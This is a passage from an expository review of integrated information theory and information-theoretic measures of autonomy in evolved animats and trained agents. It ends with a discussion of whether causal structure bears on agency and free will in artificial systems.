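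The yeast results give "stable" and "self-defined" a clear meaning, but "self-maintained" is more doubtful. Marshall and colleagues attribute the stable border to the units' control over one another, and call this self-maintenance. However, the modelers fixed the wiring, and nothing that happens in the network can damage it, whereas a living cell has to keep rebuilding the parts of its border. Albantakis says that her own animats, whose brains also stay fixed throughout life, do not address self-maintenance.

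The model also lacks the cell membrane, which most people would consider the cell's border. Marshall and colleagues suggest adding it to a larger model and calculating whether it falls inside or outside the maximum. They think it might be a helpful background condition rather than part of the system. This calculation would be a good test of the method, because biologists already have views about where a cell ends. For an animat, there is no independent answer to compare with the calculated one.

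Another objection is that Φ may not have a single value. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, recalculated it for the three-unit yeast set. (Walker was also an author of the yeast study.) Calculating Φ in IIT 3.0 requires finding the purview that each mechanism constrains most irreducibly. Several purviews often tie, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. PyPhi picks one. When Hanson and Walker followed every option, they obtained 244 different values between 0.00 and 0.83, all equally consistent with the definition. These include both zero and the published value, 0.090, so the choice among tied purviews determines whether the three units have a border. The set of eight was too large for this analysis, but Hanson and Walker expect similar results for it.

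Ties are less of a problem for the analysis of actions, because tied causes of a movement have the same α. In the calculation of Φ, tied purviews have different probability distributions, which affect the result. IIT 4.0 avoids this problem because its measure of a system's irreducibility, $\varphi_s$, compares the whole system before and after a cut without first selecting a purview for each mechanism. Ties can still occur between the states that the whole system specifies. Switching to $\varphi_s$ would also require recalculating the borders published for animats and yeast.

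### Hidden units outside the border

If Φ determines an animat's border, its sensors and motors are part of its environment, because sensors only send signals to the rest of the brain and motors only receive them. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis and colleagues accept this and identify the autonomous entity with the brain's integrated core. The hidden share, however, counts all hidden units as internal, even those outside that core.

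This matters most for feed-forward brains, which can have a high hidden share. One of the path-following animats that Albantakis analysed had a high hidden share but a Φ of zero. That share implied that its actions came largely from within, even though a Φ of zero meant there was no integrated system for them to come from. The two parts of the definition of an agent can therefore conflict when researchers apply them separately.

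One could reconcile them by crediting only units inside the complex. The slides suggest this with a diagram in which the cause of a reflex lies outside the major complex and the cause of an autonomous action lies inside it. Applied to the animat's step to the right at time step 15, this could change the score considerably. The hidden units B, C and D were all among the causes, and with an equal split the pooled hidden share was 0.56. If the complex consisted only of C and D, their share would be

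$$\frac{0.708+0.138+0.138}{2.245}=0.44.$$

Counting only the complex creates another difficulty. Suppose the complex reaches the motors through a hidden unit that only passes signals on. That relay unit is then the direct cause of every movement, and the complex isn't counted as a cause even if it determined the movement one step earlier. A researcher would have to look further back and decide whether a cause of a cause also counts as a cause of the movement. The complex can also change from one state to the next, so the same hidden unit might be internal at one step and external at another. The word "stable" in the definition rules out such an agent, but the definition doesn't specify how much change is too much.

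### An animat with 72 logic gates

The direct cause of an action can also be uninformative because it is too small. A motor neuron in the spinal cord may directly cause an arm to move, but people who ask why the arm moved usually want to know about events in the brain. *A macro agent and its actions* examines this problem in an animat that has a brain of 72 deterministic logic gates and performs its task with 97.7% accuracy. Albantakis and colleagues grouped the gates into seven larger "macro units": two sensors (S1 and S2), three internal units (A, B and C) and two motors (M1 and M2). They treated each macro unit as a black box whose state is the state of its output gate. The macro units update once every four gate updates.

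The three internal units contain 43 gates. Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ for these gates and for the three macro units that they form:

| | 43 gates | 3 macro units |
|---|---|---|
| Average irreducibility of a mechanism (φ) | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ | 0.032 | 0.213 |

Φ is almost seven times as high at the macro level as at the gate level, although the least damaging cut is the same at both. It separates one of the input gates of unit B from the gate that it feeds. At the gate level, this cut affects only the mechanisms that those two gates form individually. At the macro level, the damage spreads over the four steps of an update and affects three of the system's five mechanisms. It changes how A constrains the future, and how A with B and B with C constrain the past.

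Albantakis and colleagues always cut connections between gates, even when calculating Φ for macro units. If they had cut only the connections between macro units, a researcher could have raised Φ by grouping the gates so that weak connections fell inside the macro units. They conclude that the macro system is more autonomous than the set of gates that make it up.

They also analysed the causes of a step to the left, for which M1 is on and M2 is off:

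| Event | Cause among the gates, one gate update earlier | Cause among the macro units, one macro update earlier |
|---|---|---|
| M1 on | Both inputs to its output gate on (2.0 bits) | S1 off, A off and C on (1.30 bits) |
| M2 off | One input to its output gate off (0.415 bits) | A off (0.25 bits) |
| M1 on and M2 off, jointly | None | S1 off, A off and C on (0.35 bits) |

The output gates of the two motors share no inputs, so at the gate level each motor's state has its own cause, but their joint state has no additional cause. Since "move left" is this joint state, Albantakis and colleagues argue that the action as a whole has a cause only at the macro level.

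The causes are weaker overall at the macro level, where their strengths add up to 1.90 bits, compared with 2.415 bits at the gate level. According to Albantakis and colleagues, this is because the macro analysis averages over the possible starting states of the gates inside the motors, which makes the macro transition less certain. The sets {S1, B, C} and {S1, A, C} also tie as the cause of M1 being on, so the usual rule does not determine which set was the cause.

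The scale also affects how internal the action appears. With an equal split, the macro causes have a pooled hidden share of 0.71. At the gate level, the direct causes lie inside the motors, not in the sensors or the integrated core, so the hidden share is uninformative. One would have to trace the causal chain back several steps to reach the sensors or the core.

Albantakis and colleagues traced the action's causes backward from step 31, first through the gates inside the motors and the internal units. At step 23, two macro updates before the action, causal strength peaked at the output gates of A, B and C. Further peaks followed at intervals that matched the macro updates. These peaks occur because each output gate feeds many others and so contributes to many causes at once.

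### Objections to the macro causes

Albantakis and colleagues built the groups by hand, so the macro causes might reflect their choice of description rather than the brain. Backtracking partly addresses this concern because it used only the individual gates and still found peaks in causal strength at the groups' output gates. This suggests that the method could help find suitable groups in an unfamiliar network. However, each group in this network communicates with the others through an output gate, so a method that detects bottlenecks was bound to do well. An evolved or biological brain may have no such bottlenecks, or may have many that suggest conflicting groups.

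The search for the best scale was also far from complete. The 43 gates alone have almost nine trillion subsets, and there are many ways to group the gates in each subset. PyPhi could not calculate Φ exhaustively even for the full set of 43, so Albantakis and colleagues used the network's modular structure to identify the least damaging cut. They say that adding or removing any element would lower Φ, but acknowledge that a smaller subset or a grouping between the two levels they examined might have a higher value. Their result therefore shows that Φ can be higher for macro units than for the gates that compose them, but not that A, B and C are the right units for this animat.

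An exhaustive search could well find several maxima of Φ. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, which sets out the method of grouping, compares many descriptions of a different network. Φ was 0.453 for the individual gates, 0.080 for groups with an average of 2.75 gates, and 2.333 for groups of 11. The vast majority of groupings had a Φ of zero. A researcher who tried slightly larger groups and saw Φ drop might stop before finding the higher value.

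The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument raises a more general doubt. The states of the gates determine both the states of the macro units and every movement, so there seems to be nothing left for a macro unit to cause. Albantakis and colleagues reply that this confuses predicting an event with identifying its causes. *Causal Composition* makes the same distinction, arguing that someone can predict what a system will do from the rules for its elements, or from a table of its transitions, without knowing how its subsets constrain one another. For example, the rule for an AND gate is enough to predict its output, but finding the cause of that output takes a further calculation.

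This reply answers the claim that a complete prediction leaves no causal questions open. It is less convincing as a defense of macro causes in particular, because causes can also be analyzed at the gate level. The two columns of causes in the 72-gate animat differ both in their units and in how far back the causes lie. The macro cause of "move left" consists of the states of three output gates one macro update earlier, and these are gate-level events too. The two motors might also share causes at the gate level if one searched among all the gates four steps back and ignored the states in between. Repeating the analysis with the longer interval but without the groups would show whether the joint cause depends on the grouping or only on the time scale.

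### Units and scale in later versions of IIT

Later versions of IIT restrict which groups can count as units. The units of a brain could in principle be regions, neurons, molecules or something smaller. Albantakis and colleagues choose the scale at which the units form the system with the highest $\varphi_s$. They also require each unit to be irreducible, since otherwise one could "make something out of nothing" by grouping parts that do not belong together. A group qualifies only if its integrated information is higher than that of any of its subsets. It may be lower than that of a larger set, because a unit, unlike a complex, doesn't have to exist as an entity in its own right.

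Groups like those in the 72-gate animat may not satisfy this condition. The animat's wiring is largely feed-forward at the gate level, and a group of gates without a loop has no integrated information, so it is no more irreducible than its parts. Under the later rule, such a group would not be a unit, however much it raised the Φ of the whole system.

*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) reexamines a small example from the 2024 paper that developed this framework. Two noisy gates each approximate an AND of both gates' previous states. When both are off, each switches on with probability $p$, and when both are on, each stays on with probability $1-p$. The corresponding macro unit is on only if both gates are on. In the 2024 analysis, with $p=0.05$, the macro unit had a higher $\varphi_s$ than the pair of gates. With the revised measure, it does so only if $p$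 is above 0.096, so at the original setting the smaller scale is now preferred, even though the gates behave the same way.

The revision also has a drastic consequence for deterministic animats, which the paper does not discuss. Mayner and colleagues argue that a system must provide itself with alternative states as well as specify one of them. They therefore add an upper limit to $\varphi_s$:

$$\varphi_s \le -\log_2 p(s'\mid s),$$

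where $s$ is the system's current state and $s'$ is the next state that it specifies. In a deterministic system, $s'$ follows with a probability of 1, so the limit is zero. At the level of individual units, this removes the borders of the integrated animat in *A Tale of Two Animats*, the yeast network and the 43 inner gates of the 72-gate animat.

Adding noise would restore borders, though not always the same ones. The revised measure allows a single unit to be a complex if its state influences its own next state. For a unit that copies its own state imperfectly, $\varphi_s$ peaks at 0.427, when the unit keeps its state 74.4% of the time. A noisy feed-forward brain with one such memory unit could therefore contain a complex, whereas under IIT 3.0 its Φ would be zero.

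Mayner and colleagues point out that macro units are often less predictable than their parts, because different arrangements of the parts can produce the same macro state and because outside influences vary during a macro update. This unpredictability could give a deterministic animat a border at a larger scale even if it has none at the level of its gates, but only if its macro units were more irreducible than their own parts. It is hard to see how they could be if both have a $\varphi_s$ of zero at the gate level. None of this affects the causal strengths of the animats' movements, since the calculation of α does not use $\varphi_s$.

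## What causal scores add to Φ and to other measures of autonomy

Φ and the hidden share are two of many proposed measures of autonomy, most of which need no causal analysis. Albantakis calculated a wide range of these measures for the 97 path-following animats to see which reflect an animat's behavior and which reflect how its brain produces that behavior. If all the measures had ranked the animats alike, there would be little reason to do the more demanding causal analysis.

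### The path-following task

The animat had to walk along a path with 45-degree bends, each marked with a symbol for a left or right turn. It gained fitness for every location it visited on the path and lost 0.25 for every step off it. If it reached the goal early, it also gained the remaining time as fitness. Its sensors detected whether it was on the path, off the path or at a turn, and which symbol was there.

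| Condition | Turn symbols | Meaning of the symbols | Generations | Animats that completed every path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | The same in every trial | 50,000 | 50 of 50 |
| Two random | 2 | Reassigned in each trial | 150,000 | 31 of 50 |
| Four random | 4 | Reassigned in each trial | 150,000 | 16 of 50 |

An animat can respond to each symbol in the same way throughout its life if the symbols are fixed. With random symbols, it has to discover and remember their meanings in each trial, or use a slower strategy that doesn't need them.

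Albantakis ran 50 independent evolutions per condition and took one animat from the last generation of each. She kept the 97 that completed all the training paths, and all of these also completed two new ones. Their brains had up to four hidden units. On average, 1.9 of these were connected in the fixed condition and 3.4 in each of the others. Some successful brains in every condition had loops between hidden units and some did not, so she could compare animats that performed equally well with different wiring. (None was feed-forward in the strictest sense, since each of the 97 had at least one hidden unit that fed back to itself.)

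### Measures that need only a recording

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in a working paper, later published as *Autonomy* (2008). They start from the idea that an autonomous system's next state depends on its own present state and not only on its surroundings:

$$A_m = H(X_t\mid E_{t-1},\dots,E_{t-m}) - H(X_t\mid X_{t-1},E_{t-1},\dots,E_{t-m}).$$

Here $X$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's state given the environment's last $m$ states. The second is the uncertainty that remains given the system's previous state as well. Subtracting it prevents fresh noise from counting as autonomy. The second term is zero for the animats because their brains are deterministic. Albantakis used the sensors' states in place of the environment's,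 so the system consisted of the hidden and motor units.

According to Ay and colleagues, this measure works well for a system that can't influence its environment. If the system has full control over its environment, taking the environment's history into account hides the system's own influence. They then prefer

$$A^* = I(X_t;X_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A path-following animat fits neither description. It can't change the path, but every step it takes affects what its sensors register next.

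A related measure is the information flow from the environment into the system, $J=I(X_t;E_{t-1}\mid X_{t-1})$. If $J$ is zero, the environment's previous state adds no information about the system's current state beyond what the system's own previous state provides, and the system is informationally closed. A system that is independent of its environment also meets this condition. To exclude such trivial cases, one can calculate non-trivial informational closure (NTIC), which is $I(X_t;E_{t-1})-J$. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that this equals $A^*-A_1$.

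The table gives these quantities, in bits, for a one-unit system whose environment has a single feature, which is on half the time.

| Behavior of the unit | $A^*$ | $A_1$ | $J$ | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state, which is unrelated to the environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches on if it differed from a randomly changing environment (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
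| Always agrees with an environment that stays constant within a trial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, a recording can't show whether the unit keeps its own state or copies the environment again at every step. $A^*$ attributes the regularity to the system, and $A_1$ to the environment. An experimenter could find out by flipping the unit once. It will stay flipped if it keeps its own state and flip back if it copies the environment.

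Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, proposed a measure that is easier to estimate from data, G-autonomy. One predicts the system's state by linear regression, first from the environment's past alone and then from the system's past as well. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give a version for systems of several variables:

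$$\text{G-autonomy}=\ln\frac{|\Sigma(\varepsilon)|}{|\Sigma(\varepsilon')|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the errors of the first and second predictions, and $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of their covariance matrix. They wanted a version for groups because a variable with an exact duplicate no longer appears autonomous by itself. The duplicate's past already predicts its future, although the two together may still be autonomous.

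For normally distributed data, G-autonomy is twice the corresponding $A_m$ if both use the same number of past states and entropy is measured in natural units. This follows from Barrett, Barnett and Seth's reasoning relating Granger causality to information flow. For binary units, the two measures can differ in other ways. In the XOR case in the table, linear regression detects no relationship, so G-autonomy is zero even though $A_1$ is 1 bit. An animat's units can evolve this kind of logic, so G-autonomy is a poor choice for animats. Albantakis did not include it in her comparison.

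All these scores also depend on what one records and how often. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, give the example of a driverless car. The car seems autonomous from second to second, because its passenger's activity doesn't predict its speed, but not from one half-hour to the next, because the passenger's commands predict its location very well. Bown and Martin conclude that knowing a system's internal workings improves such measures.

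### Replacing observation with intervention

For the animats, Albantakis also calculated an interventional version of the autonomy measure, $\hat A_m$. Instead of using the frequencies with which states occurred during the task, it gives every possible starting state and sensor input equal weight, as the analysis of actual causes does. A similar quantity, effective information (EI), measures how much the probabilities of the next state change, on average, when one sets the whole previous state:

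$$EI=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} D\big(p(V_t\mid do(v))\,\|\,p(V_t)\big),$$

where $V$ is the state of the whole brain including its sensors, $v$ runs over its $N$ possible states, $p(V_t)$ is the average over all of them, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Albantakis treats EI as the one-step case $\hat A_1$, but her formulas give different results when a motor copies a sensor. Setting the sensor then determines the motor, which adds 1 bit to EI. It adds nothing to $\hat A_1$, which measures only the uncertainty that remains once the sensor's state is known.

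Albantakis sorts the measures by which aspect of autonomy they capture:

| Aspect | Question | From observation | From intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | How far does the system determine its own states? | $A_m$, $A^*$ | $\hat A_m$, EI |
| Closure | Is the system an entity separate from its environment? | $J$, NTIC | Φ |
| Agency | How far do its internal mechanisms determine its actions? | – | Hidden share |

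Informational closure concerns whether signals from outside a system add any information about its next state, whereas Φ concerns whether the system's parts constrain one another. Unlike Φ, $A^*$ and $A_1$ can't mark a system's border by reaching a maximum there, because neither ever decreases when one adds variables to the system, as Krakauer and colleagues prove. They suggest expanding a system only as long as doing so improves prediction of its future.

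More informational closure is not always better either. Masumori and Ikegami (2023) found in *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* that networks can become closed by learning to avoid stimuli. But *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) argues that when unpredictable challenges require different responses, successful regulation depends on causal pathways that carry information about those challenges. An animat that was closed to its turn symbols could not use them to choose the correct turns.

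The hidden share is the only measure in the table that concerns where actions come from. Other approaches to agency concern the effects of actions. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), for example, describes a stage in the development of agency at which a system's action adds information about its next observation beyond what its internal state provides. This could be true even of an animat whose sensors directly caused all its movements.

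### Which measures varied between brains

With $m=4$, the observational measure $A_4$ was close to zero for animats with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for those with random symbols. It varied little within each condition, even though the brains' wiring differed considerably. Albantakis suggests that with two random symbols, the bit is the animat's memory of which symbol means left in the current trial.

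That explanation can't cover all the animats with four random symbols. Albantakis says that all the animats in both random conditions had about 1 bit, but two of the 16 with four symbols had no connection to either of the sensors that register the symbols. These two can't have remembered what a symbol meant, so their bit must have represented something else, perhaps a turn they had already tried. The measure shows how much information the brain carried, but not what the information was about.

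The interventional measure $\hat A_4$ was also higher with random symbols, but it varied considerably within each condition. Albantakis reports these correlations:

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| $A_4$ and $\hat A_4$ | 0.70 |
| $A_4$ and $A^*$ | 0.85 |
| $A^*$ and EI | 0.78 |
| EI and $\hat A_4$ | 0.93 |

The correlation of 0.70 between $A_4$ and $\hat A_4$, two versions of the same measure, probably comes largely from the difference between tasks, because $A_4$ did little more than separate animats with fixed symbols from those with random ones. If that is all it did, this separation accounts for about half of the variance in $\hat A_4$ (0.70² = 0.49), and the other half reflects differences between brains that $A_4$ doesn't capture.

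The complexity of the brains' activity, which Albantakis calculated from how well the activity can be compressed, shows a similar contrast. In recordings made during the task, complexity was lowest for animats with two random symbols. When she held the sensors constant and started each brain from every possible state, the order of the conditions reversed, and these animats had the highest complexity. She concludes that the environment accounts for nearly all the complexity in the fixed condition, while brains in the other conditions are capable of more complex activity than they show during the task.

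The hidden share varied widely within each condition and did not correlate with any other measure of autonomy. Φ had no clear correlation with $J$ or NTIC.

### When Φ and the hidden share disagree

Albantakis picked out three animats to illustrate how the measures can come apart:

| Condition | $\hat A_4$ | Φ | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random symbols | High | High | High |
| Fixed symbols | Low | Zero | High |
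| Fixed symbols | Intermediate | Intermediate | Low |

The last two animats evolved under the same conditions, and both completed every path. The one with the higher Φ has the lower hidden share, and their equal success at the task gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

Two simpler brains show how this can happen. In one, hidden unit A copies a sensor and a motor copies A. Φ is zero because nothing feeds back, yet A is the only direct cause of every motor state, so the hidden share is 1. In the other, hidden units A and B copy each other while the motor copies the sensor. A and B form an integrated system, so Φ is above zero, but they don't affect the motor, so the hidden share is zero.

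If the motor in the second brain copies A instead of the sensor, the hidden share changes from 0 to 1. Φ stays the same because the motor is outside the integrated system. The interventional measure also stays at 2 bits because A and B carry the same amount of information as before. Any measure calculated only from how the hidden units affect one another would stay the same too, although the change determines whether those units control the animat's movements.

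Φ concerns a system's causal power over itself, while α concerns the causes of a single action, so a high value of one implies nothing about the other. Both are needed to determine whether an integrated system produced an action.

The lack of correlation shows that the hidden share isn't redundant, but not that it measures autonomy, since a random number would also fail to correlate with the other measures. A prediction about behavior would be better evidence. For example, if an animat's movements depend more on its hidden units than on its sensors, a brief sensor error should usually disrupt its next movement less. Albantakis didn't test this, though it would be easy to do with the same animats.

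### Whether memory counts as autonomy

When the symbols are random, an animat's memory of their meanings comes from its environment, but that memory then helps determine the animat's later actions from within. Researchers disagree about whether such a memory makes the animat more autonomous.

Ay and colleagues' measure $A_m$ excludes memories of anything that happened in the environment during the last $m$ steps. The idea is that an autonomous system should not be under external control, and stored information can be a delayed form of that control. In the brain where a sensor feeds A and A feeds the motor, the sensor's last two states determine the motor's state, but its last state alone does not. If the sensor changes at random, $A_1$ is therefore 1 bit and $A_2$ is zero. Albantakis expects that the bit she found in the random conditions might also disappear if one included more past sensor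 states.

She objects that with a long enough history, $A_m$ may measure only noise from inside the system. If a deterministic brain starts every trial in the same state, the full history of sensor inputs determines every later state, so $A_m$ must be zero however complicated the brain is. The same problem appears with two units that each hold one bit throughout a trial, where one stores the result of a coin toss made at the start and the other stores what was learned about which symbol means left. Given a complete history of the environment, the first unit has an autonomy of 1 bit and the second has none. This makes sense if autonomy means having an origin outside the environment's control, but much less if autonomy is supposed to help explain intelligent behavior, because only the second unit helps the animat find its way.

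Albantakis argues that memory makes a system independent of its immediate environment and shouldn't be discounted altogether. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. But memory alone can't make a system autonomous. Bown and Martin give the example of a tape player, whose music is perfectly predictable from its own past and unaffected by anyone playing along. The tape player's dependence on its operator becomes obvious if one records which tape is in the machine and whether it is playing, instead of recording the sound.

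The hidden share counts a memory as fully internal, while a causal chain can attribute part of the cause to the sensor reading that created the memory. Both results are valid because the first describes what is controlling the animat now and the second describes where the information came from. A single autonomy score can't give both equal weight, and the choice of $m$, or of how far back to trace a chain, largely determines which one it emphasizes.

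One can also assess a memory by testing whether the system needs it. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes Kolchinsky and Wolpert's proposal to separate causally necessary information from mere correlation by scrambling the information that a system shares with its environment. For an animat, one could flip the stored bit halfway along a path and see whether the animat then takes wrong turns. This would show whether the memory matters to the animat's success, but not whether it counts as external.

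### Tests on trained agents

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applied Ay and colleagues' measures to agents that learn by trial and error. In one experiment, an agent controlled by a neural network had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols. In some repetitions the pattern was hidden, so the agent had to rely on memory. Ingel and colleagues varied the probability of hiding it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained 30 agents at each setting.

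Ingel and colleagues divided the autonomy measure $A_1$ into unique information, which only the agent's internal state provides about its next state, and synergistic information, which requires knowing the internal state and the environment together. If the next state is the XOR of the two, all the information is synergistic. It is unclear whether the resulting bit of autonomy belongs to the agent, since its internal state provides no information about its next state unless the environment's state is also known. Ingel and colleagues speculate that unique information may be the better measure of autonomy, but leave the question open.

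$A_1$, as a proportion of all the information about the agent's next state, rose almost steadily with the probability of hiding the pattern. Ingel and colleagues then made 20% of the visible symbols wrong. Agents with more unique information tended to do better in this test, and the relationship was stronger when the pattern had been hidden more often in training. The hidden share does not yet have this kind of evidence from behavior. In a second test, which replaced the pattern with a new one, the measures predicted nothing of interest. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they couldn't.

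In another experiment, an agent collected food that appeared in the corners of a grid. Ingel and colleagues defined its internal state as the set of corners it might be heading for. When the best policy was to go after the food every time, the unique information fell to zero by the end of training, because the food's location determined where the agent was going. Getting better at a task can therefore reduce measured autonomy. But in Seth's *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a simulation of predators and prey. These two results give little reason to expect a general relationship between autonomy and competence.

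### Limits of the comparison

Ingel and colleagues did not calculate Φ or actual causes, so their experiments don't test whether Φ and the hidden share also diverge in trained agents. The evidence from brains that evolved to follow paths comes from deterministic networks with at most four hidden units. Φ and the hidden share might be more strongly related in larger or noisier brains. But neither measure could guarantee the other, because the simple brains above include exceptions in both directions.

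Albantakis also included only animats that completed every path, so she could compare brains that perform equally well, but her results don't show how the measures relate to success. The condition with four random symbols contributed only 16 animats, and none of them used both of the sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, so it was not a clear test of greater demands on memory. Success in either random condition didn't necessarily require remembering what the symbols meant.

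The reported correlations appear to combine all 97 animats. Combining conditions could hide a relationship between the hidden share and another measure if that relationship exists in one condition but is absent or reversed in another. Researchers can check this without evolving new animats, because Albantakis published the data and a Python toolbox called "autonomy". The toolbox calculates all the measures in her comparison for any small network, given the network's transition probability matrix and its numbers of sensor, hidden and motor units.

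## Whether the results bear on agency in artificial systems

The feed-forward animat and the animat with an integrated core both catch and avoid blocks perfectly, so a record of their games can't show whether either is an agent. Researchers who work with IIT generalize from cases like this. They define an agent as a unified system in which actions originate, and argue that one can tell whether an action originated in such a system from its causal structure but not from its behavior. On their view, finding out whether a robot or a chatbot is an agent therefore requires examining how its parts affect one another.

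In practice, causal structure can settle whether an artificial system is an agent only if researchers can measure enough of that structure. The requirement that an agent be a unified system comes from IIT, not from the animat experiments, and several other accounts of agency do not include it.

### Free will according to IIT

*Only what exists can cause*, by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, compares two cases in which a person's hand goes up. In the first, the person decides to ask a question. The causal process begins in a large complex in the cortex, which IIT identifies with the person's experience, and runs through the motor cortex and spinal cord to the muscles. In the second, the person is in dreamless sleep, and a burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand. This process begins in a scattering of tiny complexes, which the paper calls "dust". Only the decision is an intrinsic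 cause, meaning one that lies within an entity that exists for itself, and only such an entity can be an autonomous agent. When a rock rolls into an empty car, this is strictly speaking "dust causing dust", though it is useful to call the rock the cause of the damage.

Free will also requires the person to be conscious, imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and carry out the decision. A driver absorbed in music on an empty highway is conscious and in control of the car, but isn't exercising free will if no alternative comes to mind. A drinker who has decided to stop and then gives in to an overwhelming urge lacks control. Even if the urge arises in the drinker's brain, it counts as external because it comes from outside the main complex. This test for what is internal is stricter than the one used in the hidden share, which treats every hidden unit as internal.

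On this view the feed-forward animat isn't an agent, and the integrated animat is hardly closer to being one, because its complex consists of two hidden units, which could not represent alternatives or reasons. Both animats are also programs that run on ordinary computers. The Φ of the integrated animat is the value that a physical network with the same wiring would have, and IIT does not assign that value to the computer. The difference between the two animats would be real, in IIT's sense, only if someone built their brains as physical networks.

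Tononi and colleagues also expect Φ and causal strength to rise together, so that "the more an entity is conscious, the more strongly it can cause". The hidden share in the path-following animats had no relation to Φ, but this doesn't test the prediction, because the hidden share is a proportion and the prediction concerns total strength.

### Conventional computers

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small networks of logic gates with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them. One of the networks, PQRS, has four gates and the computer has 117, but they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. PQRS forms a single complex, whereas the computer as a whole has no integrated information. Some of the computer's parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, form small complexes, but these would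 be the same whatever network it simulated. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives Φ as 391.25 for PQRS and less than 6 for the computer, presumably for the computer's parts. These values are in "ibits", IIT's unit of intrinsic information, so they aren't comparable with causal strengths in bits.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behavior, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience. If only conscious entities can properly cause anything, such a computer wouldn't be an agent either. The objection is to how computers are built, not to silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, causal power in IIT depends on physical connections,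 whatever runs on them at a higher level.

Mayner and colleagues later changed IIT by putting an upper limit on $\varphi_s$, which weakens the example. Because PQRS is deterministic, the limit would leave it without a border at the level of its individual units, and the example would no longer distinguish it from the computer. Restoring the contrast would require repeating the comparison with noisy gates.

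A more general objection is the "unfolding argument", which Albantakis (2025) describes and answers in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. Suppose one could replace the mechanisms of a conscious system and make it unconscious without changing any of its outward responses. The original mechanisms would then be unnecessary for explaining any data about consciousness. Albantakis replies that the argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults know they are conscious, which validates their reports, and the replacement system would lack this validation.

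The reply is less helpful for agency. Nobody has first-person knowledge of whether an animat's movements originate in the animat, and Tononi and colleagues acknowledge that people can be wrong about their own agency. The case for requiring integration therefore depends on IIT being right about consciousness and on agency requiring consciousness.

### Adapting to different consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

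Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 instead, and the mouse learns of this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. Kenton and colleagues represent the mouse's decision rule as a variable in its own right, alongside variables for the ice and the placement of the cheese. An experiment that changes the placement and finds that the decision rule changes too is evidence of an agent. They prove that, under suitable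 assumptions, a series of such experiments is enough to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

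If an experimenter reversed the motors of the two block-catching animats, the state that used to move an animat left would move it right. Neither animat would adapt, because its wiring is fixed for life. But if the motors had been reversed from the start, evolution would have produced different brains. Each animat is therefore an agent only in combination with the process that evolved it, regardless of its Φ.

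Animats that follow paths with randomly assigned turn symbols are harder to classify. An animat that discovers in each trial which symbol means left will respond differently when turning has different consequences. A researcher could describe this as a change of policy or as a single fixed policy that uses memory. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) counts changes in behavior based on past interactions as one kind of adaptation, and treats agency as a matter of degree. The same question arises when a language model that is no longer being trained finds during a conversation that a tool has stopped working and switches to another.

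*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that there is no neutral answer in such cases. For some systems, equally plausible choices of causal variables lead to different conclusions about whether an agent is present. Searching for a maximum of Φ is supposed to remove this choice by finding the border in the system itself. The test of adaptation is much easier to apply, but it leaves the choice to the researcher.

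### Free will as the best explanation

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent that pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternatives to choose from. And it must control its actions, in the sense that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. List checks these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system this way. The system doesn't have to be conscious or run an indeterministic algorithm. On a realist reading, a successful explanation of this kind is evidence that the system really has these capacities, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

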